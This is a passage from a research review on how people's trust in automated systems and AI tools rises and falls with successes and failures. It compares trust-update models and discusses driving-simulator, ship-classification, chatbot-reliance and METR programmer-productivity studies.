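| After one failure | 0.898 | 0.945 |
| After ten more successes | 0.964 | 0.954 |

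Under the error-correction rule, the failure lowers trust by 0.1, and the next ten successes restore two thirds of that loss. The Bayesian user's trust falls by less than 0.02, and ten successes restore about half of it. Trust returns to its earlier level after 35 successes under the error-correction rule and after 26 under the Bayesian rule.

The rules differ most in how they treat old experience. Under the error-correcting rule with a learning rate of 0.1, each outcome loses a tenth of its influence with every later use, so the latest 22 outcomes carry about 90 per cent of the weight. The Bayesian rule weights every outcome equally, so a single failure among 51 uses leaves trust at 0.945 whether it came first or last. Each new outcome also changes the Bayesian user's trust less as experience accumulates. After 1,000 successes, one failure lowers that user's trust by only 0.001, but lowers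 the error-correcting user's trust by 0.1.

If the system never changes, the Bayesian user has the better method, because old evidence is as informative as new. The error-correcting user is poor at judging a steady, reliable system, such as the aid that fails once in 200 uses. Right after a failure, this user's trust drops to about 0.9, although the aid's reliability is still 0.995. Trust passes 0.995 after about 29 successes, and the user then overtrusts the aid until the next failure.

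The advantage reverses when the system changes. Suppose that, after those first 50 successes, an update makes the system fail half the time. After 20 more uses, 10 of them failures, the Bayesian user's trust is still 0.84. The error-correcting user's trust is about 0.56 on average, much closer to the new success rate of 0.5.

Raeth and Reising found the same trade-off when they adapted Lee and Moray's equation to model fighter pilots' trust. They gave the simulated pilots a longer memory, and assumed that inexperienced pilots put most of the weight on recent events while experienced ones spread it more evenly. In a simulated mission with seven faults, the inexperienced pilot's trust fell to 14 per cent of its maximum, compared with 19 per cent for the experienced pilot, but returned to 90 per cent about 17 minutes sooner. No real pilots took part, so these figures show only what follows from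 the assumptions.

### Which rule people follow

In 2024 psychologists tested both rules and several alternatives on data from three earlier experiments with 240 students at the University of Western Australia. The students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship they learned the right answer and then estimated the probability that the adviser would get the next one right. In most conditions the adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one condition it switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 ships.

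The psychologists fitted seven learning models to each student's estimates, plus a baseline in which the student learned nothing. The models included the Bayesian and error-correction rules, and three in which people recall particular past experiences instead of keeping a running estimate. In another, people stick with their estimate until the evidence convinces them it is wrong, then jump to a new one.

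The remaining model, a two-speed version of the error-correction rule, did best. It assumes that people keep a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally go by the slow one but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold. In this model, trust can collapse after one failure and return after the next success. As an illustration, the learning rates could be 0.05 and 0.5 and the threshold 0.3, for a user whose long run of successes has brought both estimates close to 1. After a failure, the slow estimate is 0.95 and the fast one 0.5, so the user goes by 0.5. After one more success, the fast estimate rises to 0.75, which is within the threshold, so the user returns to the slow estimate of about 0.95.

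The two-speed rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In the eighth it came second, because of one student who answered oddly. The ordinary error-correction rule usually came second. The Bayesian rule fitted poorly because students gave the latest outcome much more weight than older ones. The two-speed rule also fitted best in the condition where reliability stayed at 75 per cent throughout, so students probably weren't favouring the latest outcome just because reliability kept switching.

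Individual students differed a lot, which the averages don't show. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, one of the two error-correction rules fitted best for 26 to 61 per cent, depending on the condition. The Bayesian rule fitted best for never more than 9 per cent. The baseline fitted best for 7 to 47 per cent, perhaps because some of these students weren't trying. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a study of how people adjust their trust after each interaction, reports that decision-making biases significantly influence these adjustments.

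 Neither rule has a term for the biases in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), so even the best-fitting model leaves something out.

The ship task was also easier to learn from than most real work. The students got the right answer after every decision, had nothing else to do, and used an adviser whose errors followed no pattern. Even so, their estimates never quite caught up with the adviser's true reliability.

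If recent events affect trust this strongly, a single rating at the end of an experiment mostly reflects how the last few trials went. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, recommend averaging ratings taken throughout the experiment. They found that this average eventually stabilises with repeated use, much as drivers' trust levelled off in the cruise control study by Beggiato and colleagues. Both rules predict this levelling off during a long run of successes, so it doesn't show which rule people follow, but their predictions differ when a failure interrupts the run.

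### Take-over requests and malfunctions in a simulated car

Psychologists at Ulm University interrupted such a run in two driving simulator experiments published in 2019. The simulated car drove itself on a motorway and overtook other vehicles. Participants could play a tablet game while the automation was on, but remained responsible for supervising it. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre.

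In the first experiment, 31 people received take-over requests, which are warnings that the car has reached a limit and the driver needs to take control. About half also experienced a malfunction, in which the car signalled a problem, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

The malfunction lowered average trust from 5.69 to 5.06. Trust rose to 5.74 after the next successful manoeuvre and to 5.99 by the end of the main drive, compared with 5.72 in the group without a malfunction. This difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire straight after the malfunction was longer than the ones before and after it, which may explain a little of the drop, since ratings in the other group also fell by 0.11 at that point.

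The first take-over request caused a similar temporary dip in trust. After a second request, at the end of the drive, trust fell in both groups, and it was lower still after the automation had taken over again. The experiment stopped there, so it did not show whether trust would have recovered after a few more manoeuvres.

The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation could prevent the dip. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. Their trust barely changed after the malfunction (from 5.75 to 5.67), while uninformed participants' trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered. The explanation didn't noticeably lower initial trust, but with only eleven or twelve people in each of these groups, a modest effect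 could have gone unnoticed.

The quick rebound looks like an example of the two-speed rule, though the Ulm psychologists didn't test that rule. The malfunction in their study was also mild. The car handled the problem itself and nobody came close to a crash, so a participant could reasonably have taken the stop as a sign that the safety system worked.

### Whether failures weigh more than successes

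Many researchers hold that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Muir and Moray (1996) concluded from experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant that operators' trust tends to reflect the automation's worst behaviour.

A recent experiment with construction robots seems to support this. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), thirty people rated their trust in a robot from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 after they read about the robot and 76.5 after it delivered some material and displayed a happy face. After the robot then failed, apologised and displayed a sad face, the average was 65.6. The paper counts this as a recovery of 44 per cent of the lost trust, so the failure must have lowered the average to about 57. That is a drop of about 19 points, compared with the 11 points gained after the success.

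However, trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even when people give both the same weight. Under the error-correction rule, if a user has trust of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, trust rises by 0.01 after a success and falls by 0.09 after a failure. The learning rate is the same in both cases, but the failure is a much bigger surprise. People would be giving failures extra weight only if their learning rate were higher for failures than for successes.

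In the robot experiment, the success moved average trust 32 per cent of the way from 65.3 to the top of the scale, and the failure moved it about 25 per cent of the way from 76.5 to the bottom. By this rough calculation, participants gave the failure slightly less weight than the success. The happy face may have inflated the first figure, and a trust rating isn't a probability, so the calculation doesn't prove that successes carry more weight than failures. But it does show that trust can fall further after a failure than it rises after a success even when people don't give failures more weight.

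The kind of failure also affects trust. In process-control experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because operators can compensate for an error they can predict. Operators also tended to lose trust only in the faulty controller, not in similar, independent ones. A later series of experiments in Japan, which repeated Muir and Moray's procedure, showed that failures can have fairly small effects on trust. The results suggested that users care more about whether a failure threatens something critical than about its type.

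Failures sometimes reduce people's reliance on a system more than successes increase it because a wrong recommendation does more harm than a right one does good. In the game that Bansal and colleagues designed, workers lost four times as much by accepting a wrong recommendation as they earned by accepting a right one. A worker who thought the automated adviser, Marvin, was right 75 per cent of the time should therefore have stopped accepting its advice. This could look like an overreaction to failures even though the worker had judged Marvin's reliability correctly.

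### Whether early failures do lasting damage

Neither rule gives a first failure a greater lasting effect than a later one. Under the error-correction rule, a failure on the first use followed by 50 successes leaves trust at 0.997, almost exactly where it would be without the failure. Under the Bayesian rule, an early failure causes a larger immediate drop (from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above) than a late one, but the lasting effect is the same.

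Early failures can still lower trust for a long time if they make people stop using the system. Suppose an error-correcting user works by hand whenever trust falls below 0.48. If the first use fails, trust drops from 0.5 to 0.45 and the user switches the system off. Trust then stays at 0.45, however good the system is, because the user sees no further outcomes. If the same failure had come after ten successes, trust would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.74, and the user would have kept using the system and regained trust in it.

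Distrust doesn't always cut people off from the evidence in this way. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they trusted it less, and Muir and Moray found the same. Someone who leaves a distrusted system running and watches it closely can notice if it improves.

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, provides the best evidence of lasting damage to trust. Over 300 trials, participants identified the dominant colour in an image with a recommendation from an automated aid. Trust declined in a group whose aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent reliability, but grew in a group whose aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent. Fox and Boehm-Davis similarly found in 1998 that trust held up better when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose.

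Both update rules predict that trust should eventually rise as an aid's reliability improves from 50 to 100 per cent, so the decline counts against both. Participants may have decided early on that the aid was useless and stopped attending to its recommendations, which would have had much the same effect as switching it off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable. This doesn't imply that a single early error ruins trust in a good system, since the aid was wrong about half the time at first.

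The first Ulm experiment suggests that an early malfunction does not necessarily lower trust. Every participant experienced a malfunction during practice, before the main drive, yet average trust rose from 4.59 before the practice to 4.96 after it. But the experiment required participants to keep using the automation, while drivers who encounter a fault in the first week with their own car can leave the feature off.

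### When successes and failures are hard to tell apart

Both rules assume that the user can tell whether each use succeeded. This is reasonable when users see the right answer after each ship classification, but less reasonable for a conversation. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people worked with a talking robot, with no experimenter secretly correcting its mistakes. People trusted the robot more when its style of interaction was more responsive, but this advantage shrank as speech-recognition failures accumulated. The failures affected people's feelings about the robot more than their ratings of its reliability, so a user could become reluctant to work with a system while still rating it as fairly dependable.

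Trust can also change without a new outcome. The construction robot's apology restored some trust, although the robot had done nothing since to show that it was more reliable. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that trust changes both in jumps after particular events and continuously, as people's distance from the robot and their awareness of the situation change. The update rules cover the jumps and the slow effect of repeated outcomes, but they don't include distance or awareness.

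*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that AI systems with memory change their behaviour in response to the user, and argues that research on trust in automation therefore captures only part of what happens between people and chatbots. If an AI agent adapts to a programmer's corrections, its early mistakes become a poor guide to its present reliability. A programmer who gives most weight to recent results will then judge its reliability more accurately than one who counts every result equally.

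That works only if the programmer knows the recent results. Both rules raise trust when the programmer accepts code with a hidden bug. If the bug surfaces a month later, the programmer may blame the current version of the agent for an earlier version's error.

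## Why long experience can leave a false belief

Users can reason soundly from experience and still end up with a false belief about a system, because they see only some of the relevant events. Good systems fail rarely, so many users have yet to see a failure. Users also miss some failures, as when a programmer counts code with a hidden bug as a success. If a failure nearly causes harm but doesn't, the user may take it as proof that the system can handle such failures. And people who come to distrust a system may stop using it, in which case they won't find out if they were wrong.

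A user who has been lucky will eventually see a failure, but one who can't recognise failures can be misled for longer, because they may never learn how many there have been.

### Users who have not yet seen a failure

The hypothetical aid described earlier fails at random, on average once in 200 uses. Each use has a 0.995 chance of going well, so the chance that n uses in a row go well is 0.995 to the power n. After 100 uses, about 61 per cent of users have seen no failure, even if they check every answer. This falls to about 37 per cent after 200 uses and 5 per cent after 600.

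Even for a careful user, 200 good answers in a row are weaker evidence of an aid's reliability than they seem. An aid that failed once in 67 uses would still produce such a run about one time in twenty. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the true failure rate after n uses without a failure could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. For 200 uses, that is 1.5 per cent, three times the aid's actual rate.

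Even when failures are rare, users who divide failures by uses will estimate the failure rate correctly on average. After 200 uses, 37 per cent have seen no failures, 37 per cent exactly one, and 26 per cent two or more, and the last group's overestimates balance the first group's underestimates. The danger comes from the large group who have seen no failures, some of whom will conclude that the aid doesn't fail.

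Psychologists who study how people respond to rare events distinguish between decisions from description, where people read the probabilities, and decisions from experience, where people have to discover them. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of vaccination. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a certain vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen it happen. Parents and doctors may then disagree about the risk even though they have the same statistics.

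Hertwig and colleagues tested 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read the odds of pairs of gambles. The others saw two unmarked buttons, pressed each as often as they liked to see its outcomes, and then chose one to play for real money. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 72 per cent of the students who learned by pressing buttons, compared with 36 per cent of those who read the odds. The choice resembles a supervisor's, since watching a system takes a little effort every time and not watching it risks a rare, large loss.

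The students who pressed buttons saw little evidence, typically 15 presses per pair. Across all the problems, 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the pair with the 32-point loss, all twelve students who had seen too few losses took the gamble, compared with six of the other thirteen. Students also gave more weight to recent presses. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75 per cent of final choices, and the first half predicted 59 per cent. People also give extra weight to recent outcomes when they update their trust. This tends to make them underweight rare events, because those events have seldom happened recently.

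Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) objected that someone who has never seen a loss can't be said to underweight it. They reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account in which people give small probabilities too much weight. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a typical error of 6 percentage points.

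In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argued that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) reviewed a dozen years of research and described systematic differences between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience.

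Whichever side is right, a user who has seen no failures will probably expect too few. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If the only problem is unlucky samples, users need only see more outcomes or learn the true failure rate. If people also give too little weight to the failures they have seen, a user could know the rate and still act as if failures were rarer. The gambles can't settle this for a reliable system, because their rare events had probabilities between 2.5 and 20 per cent. An error of 6 percentage points, which is small for a gamble, is twelve times the failure rate of the hypothetical aid.

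### Failures that nobody notices

Now suppose that users look at every answer but recognise only one failure in four. The aid then seems to fail once in 800 uses. After 200 uses, 78 per cent of users have noticed no failure. After 1,000 uses, 29 per cent still haven't, compared with fewer than 1 per cent if they recognise every failure.

More experience makes this worse in one respect, because it gives the user a great deal of evidence for the wrong estimate. After 10,000 uses, the aid has failed about 50 times, but the user has noticed only about twelve of those failures and has settled on an estimate of roughly one failure in 800 uses. Ben could have corrected his estimate by counting only the answers he had checked, but this user has looked at every answer. To correct the estimate, they would need to know what share of failures they miss, and ordinary use doesn't reveal that.

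How many failures go unnoticed depends on the task. A driver will usually notice if the car drifts out of its lane, but a programmer may not notice that a report adds up the wrong column. Advice on unfamiliar subjects is even harder to judge, because people ask for it when they don't know the answer.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell a good adviser from a bad one without learning the right answers. In their experiments, participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot and then answered those five again. In the early conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always argued for a wrong answer with others.

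Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation accepted the helpful chatbot's view 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one's 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the helpful chatbot and 48 per cent for the unhelpful one. Reliance tended to start high, before the chatbot had any record of success, and to fall only when participants saw evidence of errors.

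The experiments come close to a worst case because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong (in the first experiment, participants initially got 49 per cent right from two options) and instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. Participants who were very confident in their own answer were harder to persuade of a falsehood than of a truth, so people who know a subject well probably catch more errors. In the first experiment, even after feedback showed participants that an unhelpful chatbot had got four questions wrong in a row, the chatbot persuaded 61 per cent of them on a fifth question they were unsure about.

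### When a near miss looks like a success

Some failures are noticeable but ambiguous. Suppose a lorry cuts in front of a partially automated car, which brakes late and stops half a metre short of it. The driver can count this as a success because the car stopped, or as a warning because it nearly hit the lorry.

Suppose the driver thinks it equally likely that the car always stops in such cases and that it stops only half the time. If the driver considers only that the car stopped, the probability that it always stops rises from one half to two thirds. But a car that always stops might stop with less than half a metre to spare in 5 per cent of these cases, and a car that stops half the time might do so in 20 per cent. A driver who also considers the distance should lower the probability that the car always stops to one fifth. The numbers are invented, but they show how one person could reasonably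 become more confident in the car after a near miss while another became less confident, depending on whether they noticed the distance.

A near miss is sometimes good evidence that a system can handle problems, as when the simulated car at Ulm stopped safely by itself after a malfunction. It isn't good evidence if the driver braked in time or another vehicle swerved. Drivers who brake early can't see what the car would have done, so they may count the event as a success for the car or as a failure they prevented, without knowing which is correct.

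The premise is therefore true only of some near misses and some users. Near misses can be very informative to users who look at how close the system came to failing. If a system has ten near misses for every accident, a user who counts them will learn about its weaknesses long before one who waits for an accident.

### Distrust that cuts off its own correction

The first three premises mostly explain overtrust. Undertrust can last for a different reason, which Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, so they discover their mistake when they overestimate an option, but when they underestimate one, they stop choosing it and miss the experience that would correct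 them.

For example, suppose an aid gives good answers 80 per cent of the time. Many people try it five times each and keep it only if at least four answers are good. About 26 per cent will give it up, having seen good answers only 55 per cent of the time on average. The rest keep using it and eventually learn that the true figure is 80 per cent. At the end of the trial period, the average estimate across all users is correct. It later falls to about 73 per cent, because continued use corrects the overestimates while the people who gave up still underestimate the aid.

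In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the effect to people who choose an option less often, rather than never, when they think it is worse. People who underestimate the option still get some evidence about it, but they correct their error more slowly than people who overestimate it.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when people learn slowly or imprecisely, because they are slower to drop an option after a bad start. However, they are also more likely to stay with options that really are bad. A programmer who gives every new AI agent 50 tries will reject fewer good agents than one who gives each agent five, but will also accept much more bad code from the poor ones.

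Their argument assumes that people see the results of whatever they choose, but users of automation often see a result only if they check it. People who trust a system tend to check it less, so overtrust can last as well. What users see also depends on their job. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence that people who give a system feedback only by correcting its errors can come to underestimate its accuracy. A programmer who opens an agent's work only when a test has failed could likewise underestimate the agent's accuracy.

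The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University in Canada ran the colour-judging experiment described earlier, in which participants' trust kept falling while a poor aid became perfect. The two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49, each image was visible for 1.2 seconds, and nobody told the participants which answers were right. The lab suggests that they gave up on the aid early and stopped attending to it. If so, their falling trust would be an example of the hot stove effect.

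But the participants' own accuracy rose as the aid improved, so they can't have ignored it entirely. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) tested this more directly in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Eighty people gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and could then change their answer. Their trust stayed flat whether the aid got better or worse, yet they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined. They may have done this without noticing any change in the aid, because a good aid's answer differs from a person's mainly when the person is wrong, and those may be the images people felt least sure about.

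Missing feedback does not seem to be the whole explanation. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave another 80 people the right answer after every trial, but trust still didn't follow reliability. People whose aid started perfect and fell to 50 per cent reliability trusted it more throughout, even after the change, than people whose aid started poor and became perfect. First impressions seem to have lasted despite feedback on 300 trials.

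The students in the ship-classification task also had feedback every time, but they did adjust to changes in reliability. This may be because they answered a different question. They estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time, while the Dalhousie participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system. People may be able to learn a new failure rate without changing their general opinion of a system.

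Even answers to the more specific question often stay the same after feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who, after each of 30 tasks, saw whether an AI system was right and then estimated how often it would be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases the estimate didn't change. When it did, the size of the change was on average close to what the Bayesian rule gives. Some unchanged answers may reflect rounding. If someone believes a system is right 80 per cent of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten observations, one more success should raise their estimate by less than two percentage points.

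People can also fail to notice when a system gets worse. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a tool that tracks a system's performance alongside users' trust in it. In a small test, participants' trust stayed the same on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system's performance declined.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

False beliefs are harder to explain when people experience the outcome themselves. A programmer may miss a bug in code written by an AI tool, but should be able to tell whether the tool saves time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether programmers could tell, using tools from early 2025.

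For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

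The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time a task took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer).

The programmers were reasonable judges of time in general, since their predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They had also recorded those times themselves, so their own records contained the evidence of a slowdown.

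The programmers did each task only once, with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. On average, each completed eight or nine tasks with AI and about seven without, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. Nobody could reliably detect a 19 per cent difference from so few tasks of such different lengths. Becker and colleagues could detect it only by combining the records of all 16 programmers and adjusting for how hard each task looked beforehand.

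That explains why the programmers didn't discover the slowdown, but not why they were sure of a speed-up. They may have kept their original expectation because nothing clearly contradicted it. The work may also have seemed faster because it felt easier. With AI they spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing, and some said this was easier. Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this unclear. They also found no clear sign that the programmers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

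Economists and machine-learning experts shared the programmers' optimism, predicting even larger time savings of 39 and 38 per cent. The slowdown applies to a narrow setting. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might have helped with smaller projects or unfamiliar code, because these programmers knew their own projects so well that it had less to add.

The tools have since improved a great deal. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the original programmers and 4 per cent less for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original programmers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

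METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

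Other evidence points to large gains by mid-2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

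Programmers who say today that AI makes them faster are therefore probably right, but many have no better basis for comparison than programmers had in early 2025. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people typically reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller increases in the value of their work than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they knew how far earlier estimates had been from the measurements.

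## Why users draw different conclusions from the same feedback

People who use the same system often disagree about how far to trust it. Some expect more of it at the start than others do, and some blame themselves rather than the system when it fails. Users also differ in how much they know about the system and in whether they let it attempt tasks it might fail at.

Researchers usually sort these differences using a scheme from Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation in 2015 and divided the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which may depend on age, culture or personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from the person's knowledge and experience of a particular system. For example, a driver might be wary of machines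 in general, rely on the car more in dull traffic, and trust it less after it failed to detect a motorcycle.

The scheme shows only where disagreements can start. To see how long they last, it helps to follow a few imaginary users through the same series of successes and failures.

### Four users of one system

Carol, David, Emma and Frank all use a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and update their trust by the Bayesian rule described earlier. Carol starts as if she had already seen one success and one failure, so her initial trust is 0.5. David starts as if he had seen eighteen successes and two failures, so his is 0.9. Emma starts like Carol but blames herself for half the failures and leaves those out of her count. Frank also starts like Carol but counts every failure twice.

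| User | Before first use | After 8 successes, 2 failures | After 80 successes, 20 failures | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| David, who starts optimistic | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Emma, who blames herself for half the failures | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frank, who counts failures twice | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Carol and David start with very different beliefs but nearly agree after 100 uses. Although Carol, Emma and Frank start with the same belief and see the same events, they never agree afterwards.

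Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, derived a formula for the level at which trust settles:

T = (r × u) ÷ (r × u + (1 − r) × v)

Here r is the system's reliability, u is the weight the user gives each success, and v is the weight the user gives each failure. For Emma, v is half of u, so T is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89. The user's starting belief doesn't appear in the formula. The error-correction rule, which fits most people better, leads to the same long-run average if Emma's learning rate is half as large for failures as for successes. Whatever their starting beliefs, users will therefore keep disagreeing only if they weigh the outcomes differently or see different ones.

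A firm enough starting belief can still take longer to correct than anyone would have the patience for. If David had started as if he had seen 900 successes and 100 failures, his trust after 100 uses would be 0.89, almost the same as Emma's. He would need 9,000 uses to come within 0.01 of the truth. After an hour in a laboratory, a user who started with firm, overly high trust and a user who blames themselves for failures could give the same rating, although only the first would eventually correct it.

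### Starting beliefs

What people hear about a system beforehand can strongly affect how much they trust it at first. In an experiment with 70 people, *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) compared a control group with groups who received information suggesting that automated driving was either high-risk or low-risk. The groups did not differ in their general trust beforehand, but afterwards the information accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in trust. That share depends on how sharply the messages differed, so it doesn't measure how much starting beliefs affect trust among ordinary drivers, who mostly hear less one-sided accounts.

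A survey of driver-assistance users in China gives some idea of how well people understand these systems later on. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, asked 287 owners how much they agreed with 49 statements about what their systems do and where they fail, then sorted them into four groups by knowledge. The largest group, 124 people, had a moderate understanding of the systems, and 80 people had a weak one. Another 56 knew a good deal but had only a vague understanding of lane centring, and just 27 understood both cruise control and lane centring fairly well.

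Huang and colleagues found that among owners with less than a month's experience, those with moderate knowledge rated their trust in the systems 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than those with weak knowledge. The best-informed newcomers trusted the systems much less than the moderate group. Among owners with more than a year's experience, trust did not differ significantly between the knowledge groups.

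The survey compared newcomers with veterans rather than following the same people over time, so this pattern doesn't establish that Carol and David would come to agree. There were only 23 newcomers across all four groups, and owners who tried the system, disliked it and gave it up would probably not have answered. Drivers can also agree on how much to trust a system without being right about it. In the group with weak knowledge, veterans trusted the systems 0.9 points more than newcomers did. Those veterans trusted the car about as much as better-informed drivers did, but still knew less about when it fails.

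Personality was also modestly related to trust in the survey. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of emotional stability was associated with 0.15 points more trust. Owners who had had an accident while using driver assistance reported 0.26 points less trust than the others, slightly less than the 0.30-point gap associated with a two-point difference in emotional stability.

### Explanations of failure

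Emma may be right to blame herself. If a programmer gives an AI agent a muddled instruction and gets bad code back, a clearer instruction might have worked. In that case 0.89 could be a fair estimate of how the agent would perform for a more careful user, but it is still too high as a forecast for Emma unless she starts writing better instructions.

Frank's habit of counting failures twice resembles what psychologists call the perfect automation schema, the belief that automation ought to work perfectly. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire that separately measures high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the view that a system either works or is useless. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported how much they trusted the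 aids.

People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust than others after the aid made errors, but people with high expectations did not. The two scores were only weakly related. The result for high expectations is a little surprising, because under the error-correction rule an error should reduce trust more among people who expected none. Merritt and colleagues concluded that all-or-none thinking may be the better measure of the schema. Researchers disagree about how common the schema is. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that earlier research supported it, while more recent research has contradicted it.

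People also differ in how much they think events depend on their own actions, which psychologists call locus of control. People with an internal locus tend to attribute events to their own conduct, and people with an external locus to luck or other people. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) had eighteen experienced drivers follow another vehicle on a test track, with and without adaptive cruise control (ACC). With ACC on, the drivers did more of a side task and reacted more slowly to hazards, especially those who scored high on sensation seeking, a taste for thrills and novelty. When the researchers staged an ACC failure, drivers with an external locus of control intervened later than those with an internal one.

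But the drivers' trust rose with use and stayed up after the failure, so the failure doesn't seem to have changed their opinion of the system. Personality was related to what they did, but a slow reaction doesn't show that a driver had drawn a different conclusion from the evidence. Eighteen drivers are also very few for a study of personality, and other results conflict with these. In the simulator study *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, drivers went faster and left smaller gaps when they had ACC, but it made little difference whether they were habitually fast drivers or good at ignoring distractions.

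### What users know and what they let the system try

Experts can learn more than novices from the same failures if they know what causes them. When a car's automated driving system fails in fog, an expert who knows that fog obscures the camera's view will trust the system less in fog, whereas a novice who only counts failures will trust it a little less in all conditions.

Experiencing a failure can improve users' understanding of a system without changing how much they trust it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared regular users of adaptive cruise control (ACC) with people who had never used it. After an ACC failure, participants' mental models became more accurate, but their trust did not change. Their reactions to the failure depended on their mental models, not on their trust in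 the system. A general trust rating may therefore miss what a driver has learned from a failure, so it is better to ask about the system's limits.

Greater familiarity doesn't always bring this knowledge. In the Chinese survey, people who drove more than 300 kilometres a week tended to understand their systems better than people who drove less than 100. But drivers who had held a licence for longer tended to understand them slightly worse, so years of ordinary driving don't seem to replace practice with the system.

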